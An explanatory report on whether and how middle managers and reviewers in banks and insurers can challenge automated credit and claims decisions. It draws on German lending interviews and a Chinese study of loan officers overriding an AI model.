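# Whether middle managers can challenge automated decisions in banks and insurers, and what stops them

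## What it takes to challenge an automated decision

Banks and insurers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which payments look fraudulent and which claims to pay. Many also designate a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, or can change, an automated decision before it takes effect. Regulators rely on this arrangement, and in Europe and Britain a customer's legal rights can depend on whether that person had a real part in the decision.

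The right to disagree with an automated decision is not enough by itself, because a loan officer may never use it, or may use it often and make the bank's decisions worse. The managers above that officer have the added difficulty of answering for the results of a model that other people built, approved and have the power to switch off.

### From application form to decision

When a self-employed plumber asks a bank for €15,000 to buy a van, a loan officer types in the plumber's income, debts and years in business. The bank's system fetches a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' payment histories, and a model turns these data into a score. In the classic version, each answer earns points, and the points are added up, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the American deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from March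 2007. Some lenders use several models in sequence. In Germany, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the bureau's score goes into a second, "traffic light" model inside the bank, which estimates the risk of default.

A score mostly ranks people. To turn it into a recommendation, the bank needs a threshold, so that it lends to applicants who score at or above it and declines the rest. Some banks have a person review every applicant whose score falls within a set band around the threshold.

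A human can step in at that band, where the process requires one. A person can also act earlier, on the data. In an example from the FDIC chapter, some lenders did not report their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, so a scoring model might use the highest balance a customer had ever drawn in place of the missing limit. This made the customer seem closer to the limit than they were and lowered the score. An officer who gets that record corrected changes the outcome without overruling the model. Or the officer can wait for the model's recommendation and decide differently in that one case, which is called an override. European guidelines on banks' rating models, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), allow overrides of inputs as well as outputs.

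The best reason to override an automated decision is having relevant information that the model lacks. Damel, Le Thi and Pham, in *The challenges of AI-automated banking decisions*, describe a European bank that trained models on 432,966 past decisions about overdrafts. Some approvals made no sense on the data, because the customer had few assets, high risk and low profitability. The paper file for one of them showed that the customer's parent company had given a solid legal guarantee, which no field in the database recorded. The bank could not build a reliable field for guarantees, so it removed the puzzling cases, 3.5% of the data, before training. The resulting model cannot take guarantees into account, so someone who knows about one has to be able to raise it. Researchers use the term "soft information" for knowledge that does not fit into data fields at all, such as a family's readiness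 to help repay.

Other decisions follow roughly the same path, with some differences. A pricing model produces an amount instead of a yes or no, so staff usually adjust the price within a range, and nobody can point to a plainly wrong answer. Fraud systems often hold a payment within seconds, and an analyst then reviews the alerts. In claims, the customer has already paid for cover, and the reviewer, sometimes a doctor, judges whether the policy requires the insurer to pay.

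### The levers, and who holds them

A middle manager here is someone between front-line staff and executives who runs a credit, underwriting, claims or fraud team and is responsible for its results. A reviewer is the loan officer, underwriter, claims doctor or fraud analyst who looks at a single automated output and may accept or change it. Managers also review some cases, mostly large or awkward ones.

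Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who introduces an algorithm to pursue a goal, from the practical decision-maker, who decides individual cases, in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. On a benchmark dataset, they found that the practical decision-maker could change results significantly by departing from the algorithm in only a limited number of cases, and that this could work against the strategic goals. Middle managers work between these two decision-makers and have to defend each to the other.

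The power that managers most clearly have is to override the decision in an individual case. Banks commonly tie this power to the size of the exposure. Damel and colleagues report that at the overdraft bank, the level of authority depended on the type of customer and the amount. Above their limit, managers escalate, which means passing a case or a concern to someone with more authority or expertise.

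Any other challenge is a model-level challenge, an objection to the model's data, threshold, rules or use. Managers are well placed to notice when one is needed. In an FDIC illustration, the bureau's chart predicts one bad account in twenty at a given score, but the bank is getting five in twenty. A manager with a year of the team's loans to compare might notice this, though no single file would reveal it.

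Acting on it is harder. The threshold reflects how much loss the bank will accept in exchange for more lending, so it usually belongs to senior credit officers or a risk committee, and the team's manager can only argue for a change. In principle, anyone can report a fault. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three American agencies issued in April 2026, says that business managers "may raise questions about the methods or assumptions", particularly when results surprise them. But the guidance is not enforceable, and it does not require anyone to answer.

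Under the more detailed scheme of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2024), a model owner is accountable for the model's development and use, developers build it, validators judge it independently, and users rely on its output for business decisions. Users typically identify the need to change a model, but they do not approve the change. The PRA's *Overview of the principles* makes whoever approves a model responsible for seeing that the validators' recommendations lead to action. Most middle managers would count as users. But an owner can also be a user, and a lending manager who owns the scorecard has far more power than one who only receives its scores.

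Pausing a model is the strongest way to challenge it, but sources differ on who can do so. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a possible loan system in which a loan officer or risk manager makes every final decision and can suspend the AI on finding systemic bias. The PRA says the control functions need authority to restrict a model's use, which places that authority outside the lending team. If the model comes from a vendor, even those functions may lack the code, data or method, as the Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges. The bank can then adjust the output or stop using the product, but it may be unable to fix the model.

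### Two opposite errors and five conditions

Managers who have the power to challenge an automated decision may still use it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it misses, despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. MIT Sloan describes this aversion as especially common in highly uncertain fields such as medicine and financial investing. Correcting one of these errors can cause the other. If a manager tells the team to be more sceptical, they will probably catch more of the model's mistakes but also reject more of its good decisions.

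In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and conclude that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Applied to a credit or claims department, with one addition, these requirements become five conditions: authority, information and the skill to use it, time, incentives that do not punish disagreement, and a working escalation route.

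Challenging an automated decision takes real authority to change it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", where a person seems to have influence but makes no difference. An override form that is always refused would be one example. Loan consultants at one large German bank do not have even that. For *'Let Me Explain'* (2025), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić interviewed 55 of the bank's loan consultants and 15 customers, but not the consultants' managers. Since 2017, the consultants have entered the data, clicked for a decision and explained it to the customer, but they have had no say in the decision itself. Better training or more time would not give them that authority.

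Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs more than access to the relevant cue and must also notice it and interpret it correctly. The plumber's loan officer needs to know what the model has already counted. If the score already reflects an irregular income, an officer who declines the loan for that reason counts it against the applicant twice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends building skill by training on cases in which the system's answer is known to be wrong.

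Reviewers need enough minutes for each case and enough attention to judge it. If a model is right nineteen times in twenty, the reviewer spends most of the day confirming its decisions, and people are bad at staying alert through that. Shortage of time damages judgement, but whether it makes people defer to a model more or override it more depends on the setting. At the clothing chain Zara, most managers were more likely to depart from a pricing tool when it gave them too many recommendations to check, according to the business school IESE.

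Incentives also affect whether people challenge a model's decision. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* asks that overriding not harm anyone's career under such targets. Fear of blame can also discourage overrides, because an officer who loses money after overriding the model has to explain a personal mistake rather than point to the model. Sales bonuses can have the opposite effect, making officers quick to find reasons to approve loans below the threshold.

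The last condition, escalation, matters most to managers because the override is the only remedy they control themselves. An escalation route works if it reaches someone who can act and the manager gets an answer. American banking regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism of a model by people with enough standing to get it changed.

### When review reduces errors

Even a well-supported reviewer can do harm. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer at rate e. The reviewer catches a share d of its errors and wrongly reverses a share f of its correct outputs. If there are only two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong one makes it right, the error rate after review is e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f. That is lower than e only when

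e·d > (1 − e)·f

A reviewer who fixes some of a model's errors can still increase the total by reversing correct decisions. Suppose a bank's model gets 5% of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 errors but adds about 48 new ones, because 950 decisions were correct to begin with. The bank ends up with about 78 wrong decisions. If the reviewer wrongly reverses only 2% of the correct decisions, the new errors fall to 19 and the bank ends up with 49 wrong decisions, one fewer than without review.

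The condition also says that d divided by f must exceed (1 − e) divided by e. For a model with 5% errors that ratio is 19, so the reviewer has to be nineteen times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. At 20% errors the ratio is only 4, and at 1% it is 99. Review is easiest to justify where the model is weak, and a single average can hide where that is. Damel and colleagues found that their models agreed with the bank's earlier decisions in anything from 97% of cases in one customer segment to 28% in another, a group of high-end retail customers. (This is agreement with staff. Whether the customers repaid is another question.)

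Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a person's skill at spotting errors from their readiness to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI output. In the letters used here, sensitivity is Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of about 1.4. Suppose she keeps that skill but objects only when she is much surer. On the standard assumptions, she might then catch 12% of errors and wrongly reverse 0.5% of correct outputs, fixing 6 errors and making 5. By objecting less, she has gone from doing harm to doing a very small amount of good. A test that counts only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion", in the paper's words, and would have scored her as getting worse.

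Lending errors differ in cost, though we have treated them as equal so far. A bank might lose €5,000 on a loan that goes bad and forgo €500 of profit when it turns away a good customer. If the more careful reviewer, with f at 2%, checks 1,000 refusals, she approves 20 good customers, worth €10,000, and 19 bad ones, who cost €95,000. She removes one error on balance but loses the bank €85,000. If the careless reviewer, with f at 5%, checks 1,000 approvals, he stops 20 bad loans, saving €100,000, and turns away about 48 good customers, forgoing €24,000. He adds about 28 errors on balance but makes the bank about €76,000. Before the reviewer's wages, review pays when e·d·B exceeds (1 − e)·f·C, where B is the benefit of each error fixed and C is the cost of each error made. These figures cover only the bank's costs. They leave out, for example, the loss to a plumber who could have repaid a loan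 for a van but was refused.

The overdraft bank's approach was consistent with this arithmetic. It capped automated approvals at €500 to €1,000 because a wrong approval puts its money at risk. When the model would block a payment, the bank let staff make the final decision.

Overrides work through d and f, one case at a time, but a manager who successfully challenges the model itself lowers e, its error rate. Cutting that rate from 5% to 4% would remove ten errors per thousand decisions before any reviewer opened a file, compared with the one error that the careful reviewer removed.

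### Reading an override rate

Banks can count overrides easily, so the override rate tends to serve as a proxy for the quality of oversight. The rate equals e·d + (1 − e)·f, where the first term is good reversals and the second is bad ones, so the total alone can't show how many of each there were. The table extends the example, and its last two rows are invented to have the same override rate.

| Model's error rate | Share of errors caught (d) | Share of correct outputs reversed (f) | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Override rate |
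|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% | 50 | 78 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 50 | 49 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.5% | 50 | 49 | 1.1% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 20 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 15% | 10% | 0.6% | 150 | 140 | 2.0% |

A low override rate, such as 2%, does not by itself prove that reviewers defer to the model or that the model is good, because careful reviewers of a good model and passive reviewers of a bad one can both produce it. The rate also leaves out much of how staff try to influence decisions, such as editing inputs until the model gives the score they want, or requesting overrides that a superior refuses.

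High override rates worry supervisors more. The FDIC chapter calls a high volume of overrides "equivalent to having no cut-off score". That warning is fair if the score predicts losses well, which the chapter assumes. The chapter also allows for a temporary rise in overrides while a bank gains confidence in a new system. A manager who remembers only the warning will treat every override as a fault.

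Outcomes are more informative. Bahrain's central bank, the CBB, requires banks to identify who approves overrides of a model's ratings and to track the performance of those cases separately. When staff approve a loan against the model, the bank can see whether the borrower repays. Loans that staff refused against the model leave no repayment record, and neither do the model's own refusals, so ordinary banking data can't show part of d and f. Experimenters can measure more because they know the right answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks only at cases where a person initially disagreed with the AI, and measures separately how often people accepted its advice when it was correct and when it was wrong. A bank could measure some of this by planting cases with known answers in the queue.

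### The shortage of evidence on managers

There are few direct studies of middle managers challenging models in banks and insurers, and the closest ones come from other industries. Zara's managers could override their pricing tool, and IESE reports that clearer feedback on the revenue they earned led those who overrode it most to follow it more. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers rating staff could choose whether to follow an algorithm. Their wish to protect working relationships brought back the bias that the algorithm was meant to remove. Managers in both studies were deciding individual cases, so neither shows what happens when a manager tries to get a model changed.

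Most of the evidence from finance concerns loan officers, claims staff and analysts. It should apply reasonably well to managers when they do the same work, such as deciding large loans that exceed an officer's limit. It applies poorly to challenges to the model itself, where a manager may have spotted the fault months ago and still be waiting for the committee responsible for the threshold to act.

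## German consumer lenders: who may overrule the credit score

When a German bank's computer recommends refusing a consumer loan, the adviser sitting with the customer can usually do little about it. A risk analyst in another department has far more freedom, but mostly sees cases in which the computer gave no clear answer. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) traced this division in *Crediting Humans* by asking people in and around the industry how lending works.

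The study began with a roundtable of 13 experts, followed by 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to customer advice, auditing and IT. The other nine came from organisations such as the credit bureau Schufa, the financial supervisor BaFin and debt-counselling services. The study covers consumer loans of up to about one million euros, a common limit above which banks involve more people. Each bank sets its own limit, based mainly on its size and strategy, according to BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023). The findings are mainly about two kinds of reviewer, the front-desk adviser and the risk analyst, and managers appear chiefly as the people who make the rules.

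### Green, yellow and red

A customer applies online, in a branch or through an independent adviser. The bank's system then combines an internal rating, based on income, spending and account history, with an external score, usually Schufa's, which reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of current loans. The system displays the resulting recommendation as a traffic light. The table is partly based on *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a longer German account of the same interviews.

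| Light | Recommendation | What the front desk can do | Who can decide differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve | In practice, follow it | Rarely anyone |
| Yellow | No clear answer | Add an opinion that binds nobody | A risk analyst, who makes the decision |
| Red | Refuse | Point out an exception, or pass on the customer's request for another look | Someone at a higher level, in exceptional cases |

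Advisers can look up the score and the data behind it, but the system does not display either by default, and the interviewees said few advisers look.

The analyst who receives a yellow case gets the automated rating along with everything else the bank knows about the customer. A credit-risk expert told the researchers that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. Analysts reportedly make only one or two decisions a day. That pace is practical for a mortgage but hardly for a €5,000 loan, so this description probably fits larger loans best. However, one interviewee thought that supervisors increasingly prefer automated processes to human discretion.

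Sending doubtful cases to a person makes good use of the analyst's time. If the system would get 40% of the yellow cases wrong, review reduces errors as long as the analyst is more than one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. At an error rate of 5%, the analyst would have to be more than nineteen times as likely. Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation for other automated decisions too. But the light turns yellow only when the data look doubtful. If the data leave out the fact that matters most, the customer can get a clear red, and the mistake will be caught only if somebody at the front desk notices it.

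The bank's management sets the rules, including the cut-off between green and yellow scores, and IT staff build them into the system. Front-desk staff have no say in the cut-off. A branch manager who thinks the bank refuses too many applicants on parental leave can refer individual cases to their superiors but cannot change the rule.

BaFin found that some banks grant instalment loans fully automatically, mostly with no employee involved. With new customers, an employee may document the rating, confirm the terms and enter them in the contract, but this is clerical work. Mayer and colleagues interviewed loan consultants in much the same position, who enter the data and explain the result.

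Local managers have even less power when the software belongs to another bank. Many German banks, including most cooperative banks, sell a partner bank's consumer loans, according to *Automatisierte Kreditberatung für Privatkund:innen* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026), a study from the Hamburg institute iff that draws on interviews with bank staff, brokers and consumer advisers. The local adviser uses the partner's program, which decides automatically, and the local bank cannot influence it. The adviser can offer a loan from another cooperative bank instead, but that bank may take up to a week to decide, and many customers prefer the instant answer.

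Some customers are turned away before they get a traffic light. A consumer adviser told Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ about people whose meeting at the bank ended as soon as the bank's employee had looked up their score. She could not tell whether this was the bank's policy or the employee's own habit. A branch manager could correct a habit but would have to argue with head office about a policy.

German courts have differed on how much the score decides. In 2025 a court in Bayreuth found that banks regularly refuse consumers with poor scores without checking further, because individual review costs too much in mass-market lending. In another case, a Munich court attributed the refusal to the customer's proven missed payments and not to the score alone. How much lenders rely on the score can also affect customers' rights, since the EU's top court held in its 2023 Schufa judgment that a score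 may itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

### Cases that do not fit the form

An adviser at HypoVereinsbank, a large bank in Munich, told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage, a case the standard process could not handle. The adviser had not thought the loan possible, but a caseworker found the parents' situation understandable and said to process the application by hand, and it went through. The result depended on both the adviser, who knew the customers' story, and the caseworker, who had the authority, and another caseworker might have refused.

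The other example was a couple in which the man had accepted severance. The money was enough to live on until his pension started in exactly ten months. The rating system counted him as having no income, and the adviser expected it to recommend refusal every time.

Some invented figures show why. Say the couple have no other income, spend €2,500 a month and want a loan with monthly instalments of €400. They need €2,900 a month, or €29,000 over ten months. A severance payment of €40,000 covers this and leaves €11,000, and after that the pension has to cover the €2,900 a month. A person can check this in a few minutes. A rule that looks only at this month's income and outgoings compares €0 with €2,900, so the light turns red.

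The severance payment and the pension both come with documents that state an amount and a date, so neither is soft information in the strict sense, and a bank could add fields for them. Lending software already does something like this for housing costs. In a program that Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ describe, applicants who own no home are expected to enter a rent or explain why they pay none. If an applicant lives rent-free with a partner, the bank adds a standard amount for housing or makes sure the arrangement is permanent.

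A case that staff process by hand can also be evidence of a fault in the form. One severance case is a reason to override the score, and thirty in a year would justify challenging the model itself.

Online applicants may have no one to whom they can explain their circumstances. The HypoVereinsbank adviser complained that many web forms and apps have no free-text field, so customers cannot mention a severance payment even if they know it matters. Züger and colleagues point out that as banks automate more, applicants take over part of the adviser's job, because nobody else is left to make sure the data describe them accurately.

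The same adviser also described a case of poor human judgement. Someone in the credit department refused a business customer's application that looked sound, because the bank had once had a default in that sector. Suppose 3% of borrowers in an ordinary sector default, independently of one another, and the bank has lent to 30 of them. The chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The bank should therefore expect about one default, which is no reason to avoid the sector.

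The mistake is also hard to discover, because if the analyst refuses everyone in the sector, none of them can prove the analyst wrong by repaying a loan.

In the severance case, the reviewer knew something about the applicant that the system had no field for. In the sector case, the analyst remembered something about a different borrower, and the rating may already have accounted for the sector's record. A manager asked to approve an override could reasonably start by checking which case the override resembles.

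Some banks apparently let staff refuse a loan on much weaker grounds. Damar-Blanken, whom Züger and colleagues also interviewed, recalled a bank's representative saying at a conference that the bank will turn down a consumer loan if an employee has a bad gut feeling about it, even though everything looks good. She added that this happens more with property loans. Her account is second-hand and concerns one bank, but it suggests that an adviser who cannot overturn an automated rejection may sometimes be able to block a loan the system has approved.

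This could protect customers as well as harm them. A debt counsellor told Züger and colleagues that some loan applications contained clearly embellished figures and that, on a closer look, the loans should not have been granted. An experienced adviser might have caught these. The interviews do not show how often advisers are right when they have a bad feeling about an application.

### What makes staff object or keep quiet

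Züger and colleagues list fourteen factors that affect human reviewers, seven about people and seven about the technology. The most basic is decision latitude, or how far someone may depart from the recommendation. Analysts have plenty of latitude, while advisers have little. The researchers do not assume that more latitude is always better, and the sector case supports their caution.

A bank's "error culture" covers what it treats as a mistake and what happens to people who make or point out one. If a bank counts only defaults as errors, wrongly refusing the severance couple would not count as one, so staff would have nothing to report.

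Staff who fear serious consequences may be less willing to depart from the recommendation, although the researchers note that such staff may also examine the case for longer. The bank's error culture, meaning whether it discusses the system's weaknesses openly or treats internal criticism as unwelcome, is another possible obstacle. All of this is plausible, but the published findings don't show how often error culture stops anyone, and they contain no case of an employee who suffered for an override or whose complaint about the system went nowhere.

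Managers have more control over how the bank records the system's errors. If advisers and caseworkers write down why they processed a case by hand, their manager can show senior management that the same field keeps causing trouble. Otherwise, each caseworker solves the problem afresh and the rule stays as it is. Züger and colleagues warn that a system's decisions stop improving when nobody identifies and analyses its mistakes.

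Outside reviews can also catch faults. BaFin examined the characteristics of customers assessed by automated systems and found that a few rating procedures discriminated, for example by gender. Banks have since revised those procedures.

The study also lists incentives, such as rewards for loan volume or for accurate forecasts, but does not measure their effects.

Reviewers' views of their own profession also influence how often they disagree with the system. Most interviewees thought human expertise was central and superior, but others considered the automated recommendation more "objective". Several valued long experience, and the credit-risk expert said that someone with ten years in the job knows very quickly where to look. But routine can also make people careless, and the analyst who remembered the old default was also relying on experience.

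### Rules that staff took for AI

Many of the people interviewed could not accurately explain the system they worked with. Managers told the researchers that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but some staff who regularly used it called it AI. The HypoVereinsbank adviser was unsure but thought it probably was. Others thought it could do much more than it could.

What advisers know about the system affects whether they object to its decisions. If an adviser knows that it refuses anyone with a zero in the income field, the customer with the severance payment is an obvious exception, and somebody at the bank is responsible for the rule. An adviser who believes that an AI has weighed up the customer's whole situation may assume that it has already allowed for the payment. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) warns that staff who don't understand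 the system may also question it too much.

BaFin's account makes the staff look less mistaken. BaFin says that automated lending decisions typically use logistic regression, which estimates from past loans how strongly each characteristic is linked to default, and it counts this as machine learning. The two accounts may describe different banks, since BaFin drew on its data about smaller institutions, while several of Züger and colleagues' interviewees worked for HypoVereinsbank or Commerzbank. The accounts may also describe different parts of one process, since a regression can produce the score and management's rules can then turn it into a colour.

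A manager who wants to challenge the result needs to know which part is at fault. If the threshold is too strict, that is a matter for senior management. If the score gives too much weight to some characteristic, the manager needs data on past loans and someone who can re-estimate the model. That person often works at an outside firm, because most German banks or their associations use external providers to develop these systems. With logistic regression, the bank can at least explain a refusal to its own staff by saying how much each characteristic counted.

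According to Züger and colleagues, no single person or institution fully understood the whole process. They suggest appointing someone to oversee all of it and keep everyone else informed. A middle manager could do this, but would need access to the rules and the people who maintain them, which branch and team managers do not normally have.

### How much the interviews can support

Interviews are good evidence of what people believe they are allowed to do, but much weaker evidence of what they actually do. The study includes no figures for how often scores are overridden or what share of applications turn yellow. It also did not track repayment, so we do not know whether the parents on leave kept up with their mortgage.

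The examples also come from few sources. The parental-leave, severance and sector cases all came from the same adviser, who looks after business customers. One of them involved a mortgage, and BaFin found no fully automated decisions in the mortgage market, where staff have to check the data and the property's value anyway. An adviser handling small consumer loans may have much less discretion. At least four of the 19 people interviewed worked for HypoVereinsbank. The published list of interviewees includes nobody from BaFin, although the text says BaFin took part. The researchers warn that practice elsewhere may differ.

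They nevertheless conclude that human knowledge and experience are indispensable at the current level of automation. The special cases support a narrower claim, that someone must be able to handle facts the form leaves out. Whether human review improves lending overall depends on how manually approved loans perform and how many good customers analysts reject.

A bank could check the first of these from its own files by comparing the loans staff approved against the system with what it would have earned by refusing them. Suppose staff approve 200 loans by hand that the system would have refused, and six of them, or 3%, default, compared with 2% of green loans. If a good loan earns €500 and a bad one loses €5,000, the 194 good ones bring in €97,000 and the six bad ones lose €30,000. Before paying the staff, the bank is €67,000 better off than if it had refused them all, despite the higher default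 rate, and it would break even at a rate of about 9%. Züger and colleagues call for research that compares partly human processes with fully automated ones, but did not attempt it themselves.

The project has not produced such a comparison. HIIG's December 2025 article is an English version of a text from April 2025 and summarises the same interviews. HIIG's project page, *Human in the Loop?*, shows that the team did its fieldwork on lending between May and September 2024 and then moved on to content moderation and aviation. The project runs until September 2027, but the page lists no further study of credit.

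The 2026 iff study offers some newer evidence, particularly on partner banks' software, but it is not a fully independent check on Züger and colleagues, who interviewed Damar-Blanken. She and Yücedağ also cite them for the claim that bank staff have a limited understanding of automated systems. Neither study follows a manager who tried to get a lending rule changed.

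## A Chinese small-business lender: when officers improve on the AI

A lender in China's Zhejiang province has tried three ways of deciding on loans to small businesses. Its loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020. In 2021 the company handed every decision to an AI model, and in mid-2023 it hired new officers to make the final decision on the model's recommendations. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the company's records to work out when those new officers improved on the model and when they made things worse, which is close to the comparison that Züger and colleagues called for.

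The study covers 24 officers, who are reviewers, not managers. It is relevant to managers mainly because of the officers' targets. Someone above the officers decided what the targets would count, and the company changed that halfway through the year studied.

### Why the company brought people back

The company brought officers back because the model was refusing too many applicants. The model had charged risky borrowers enough interest to make up for the risk, until Chinese regulators capped rates.

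Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a fifth of a group of shopkeepers default, and each default costs the lender 80% of the loan. The lender loses 16 yuan for every 100 it lends to the group, so the shopkeepers who repay must pay 20% interest for it to break even, before wages and funding. If interest is capped at 15%, the model has to reject the whole group. An officer who can pick out the shopkeepers with only a 10% chance of default can lend to them profitably at 15%, because the lender earns 13.5 yuan in interest per 100 lent and loses 8 to defaults. The cap therefore made an officer's knowledge of individual borrowers more valuable.

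Regulators have since gone further. Caixin's *China Caps Borrowing Costs Charged by Micro-Loan Companies* (2026) reports that the total cost of such loans is capped at 24% a year, and that the cap is due to fall to about 12% by the end of 2027. The officers in the study charged 14.5% on average in 2024. If the new rules cover this lender, it will have to charge similar borrowers less, and a model that nobody adjusts will presumably reject even more of them.

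### Half an hour and the final decision

Applicants apply through an app, a website or a branch. A customer officer, whose job is to bring in business, helps fill in the form and collects the documents. The model then assesses the applicant using more than 20,000 variables, including data from the central bank's credit registry and outside vendors, and records of personal spending. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term.

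The company assigns the case to a loan officer at random. The officer meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, decides on all four points and has to record the reasons. The officer technically approves a credit line, on which customers draw four times on average.

These officers have the authority that the German front-desk advisers lacked, and they use it. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. They also changed the terms, approving 161,846 yuan on average (about €20,000) where the model suggested 126,947, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and for about 25 months instead of 17.

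The officers also seem to have reasonable time for each application. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, or about three per working day, although refused applications would add to their workload.

By the FDIC's standard, a lender with this many overrides effectively has no cut-off, and a manager could cite them as grounds for challenging the model itself. But the company had hired the officers to approve more loans, so they may simply have been doing what it wanted.

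### How to value an officer's decision

For each loan, the study compares the profit under the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit under the AI's terms:

contribution = 100 × (profit under officer's terms − estimated profit under AI's terms) ÷ amount the borrower drew

In an invented example, the AI recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 16% interest, and the officer approves 200,000 at 12%. The borrower draws 100,000 for a year and repays it all. If the money costs the lender 2%, the officer's decision earns 10,000 yuan. The researchers assume that people borrow in proportion to their limit, so under the AI's terms the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 and the lender would have earned 7,000. The officer's contribution is therefore 3,000 yuan, or 3% of the 100,000 drawn.

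In the revised version of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), officers contributed an average of 0.209% over 18,490 loans, or 209 yuan for every 100,000 lent. They added value in 57% of loans and reduced it in 43%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, was 6.164%, about thirty times the average.

The average doesn't reliably show that officers beat the model, because its sign depends on the interest rate the researchers assumed for loans the AI wanted to refuse. In the 2025 version of the study, the average was negative, at −0.495%. That version used the rate the AI recommended, which was often so high that borrowers might not have accepted it. The revision used a more realistic rate, the average on the previous month's loans, because the researchers reasoned that the company would have lent the money to somebody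 else. This change lowered the AI's estimated profit from 13,377 yuan per loan to 12,109, while the officers' actual profit was 13,153 yuan in both versions.

A deeper problem is that the study assumes a borrower would have defaulted under the AI's terms exactly as under the officer's. Suppose the borrower in the invented example repays only half the 100,000 yuan and no interest. Ignoring funding costs, the officer's loan loses 50,000 yuan and the AI's smaller loan would have lost 25,000, so the officer's contribution is −25%. But perhaps the borrower defaulted because the loan was too big, and would have repaid the smaller one. The AI's loan would then have earned about 7,000 yuan, and the officer's true contribution would be −57%. Liu, in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a response to the study for a May 2026 conference, calls this assumption the "most troubling" because it implies that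 the AI's recommendations contain no extra information about who will default.

The assumption is especially hard to defend for loans the AI recommended refusing. When one of these borrowers defaults, the calculation still counts part of the loss against the AI. If the company would have lent the money to other borrowers instead, the AI's side of the comparison should include their defaults, not this borrower's.

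Chen and colleagues respond that the results look similar when they keep only the 15,513 loans that never went into default, which the company defines as being ten days late. This is a useful check on which circumstances help or hurt officers, but it can't show whether officers avoid defaults better than the model would.

The data also contain only approved loans, because the company did not keep the applications that officers refused. Liu suggests at least counting the applicants whom the AI would have accepted but an officer refused. Liu says the concern is small if they make up less than 5% of applications but serious at 20 or 30%.

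### What made officers better or worse

Even if the average is unreliable, the study can still compare different kinds of decision. Chen and colleagues ask when an officer's judgement helps. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, whose profit formula the study borrows, had instead compared human with automated underwriting of car loans, and Costello, Down and Mehta had tested extra discretion in trade credit.

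They look at three influences. The first is soft information, which they find in the officers' written comments. The second is agency problems, where an employee's interests differ from the employer's. The third is behavioural and includes algorithm aversion and mental fatigue. The records don't measure any of these directly, so each needs a proxy, something recorded that usually goes along with it. The last column of the table converts each effect into money per 100,000 yuan lent.

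| Proxy in the company's records | Read as | Effect, in standard deviations | Yuan per 100,000 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | Soft information | +7.5% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | Soft information | +7.1% | +440 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | Soft information | +5.9% | +366 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | Soft information | +3.6% | +219 |
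| Comment discusses business prospects | Soft information | +3.5% | +215 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | Agency problem | −16.2% | −998 |
| Officer is behind colleagues' usual loan count | Agency problem | −11.4% | −700 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | Agency problem | −9.7% | −596 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | Algorithm aversion | −23.8% | −1,465 |
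| Officer requests documents the AI has already processed | Algorithm aversion | −7.8% | −481 |
| Approval falls around a public holiday | Fatigue | −6.2% | −385 |
| Approval falls in the busiest hours | Fatigue | −3.8% | −233 |

These effects are small compared with how much officers' contributions vary from loan to loan. Together, the twelve proxies, the month, the industry and the individual officer account for about 3% of that variation. A manager could use the proxies to decide which loans to check first, but not to judge a single decision.

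The soft-information results seem plausible. One officer noted that the son of a food-processing client was willing to share the interest payments. Another explained that a borrower's debts had jumped because of a house renovation, which was now complete, much as an adviser might have explained the German couple's severance payment. In the 2025 version, an explanation for a lawsuit was worth about 1,066 yuan per 100,000 when the officer was overturning a refusal, but only 164 when the AI had recommended approval. These figures rest on the older assumption about interest rates.

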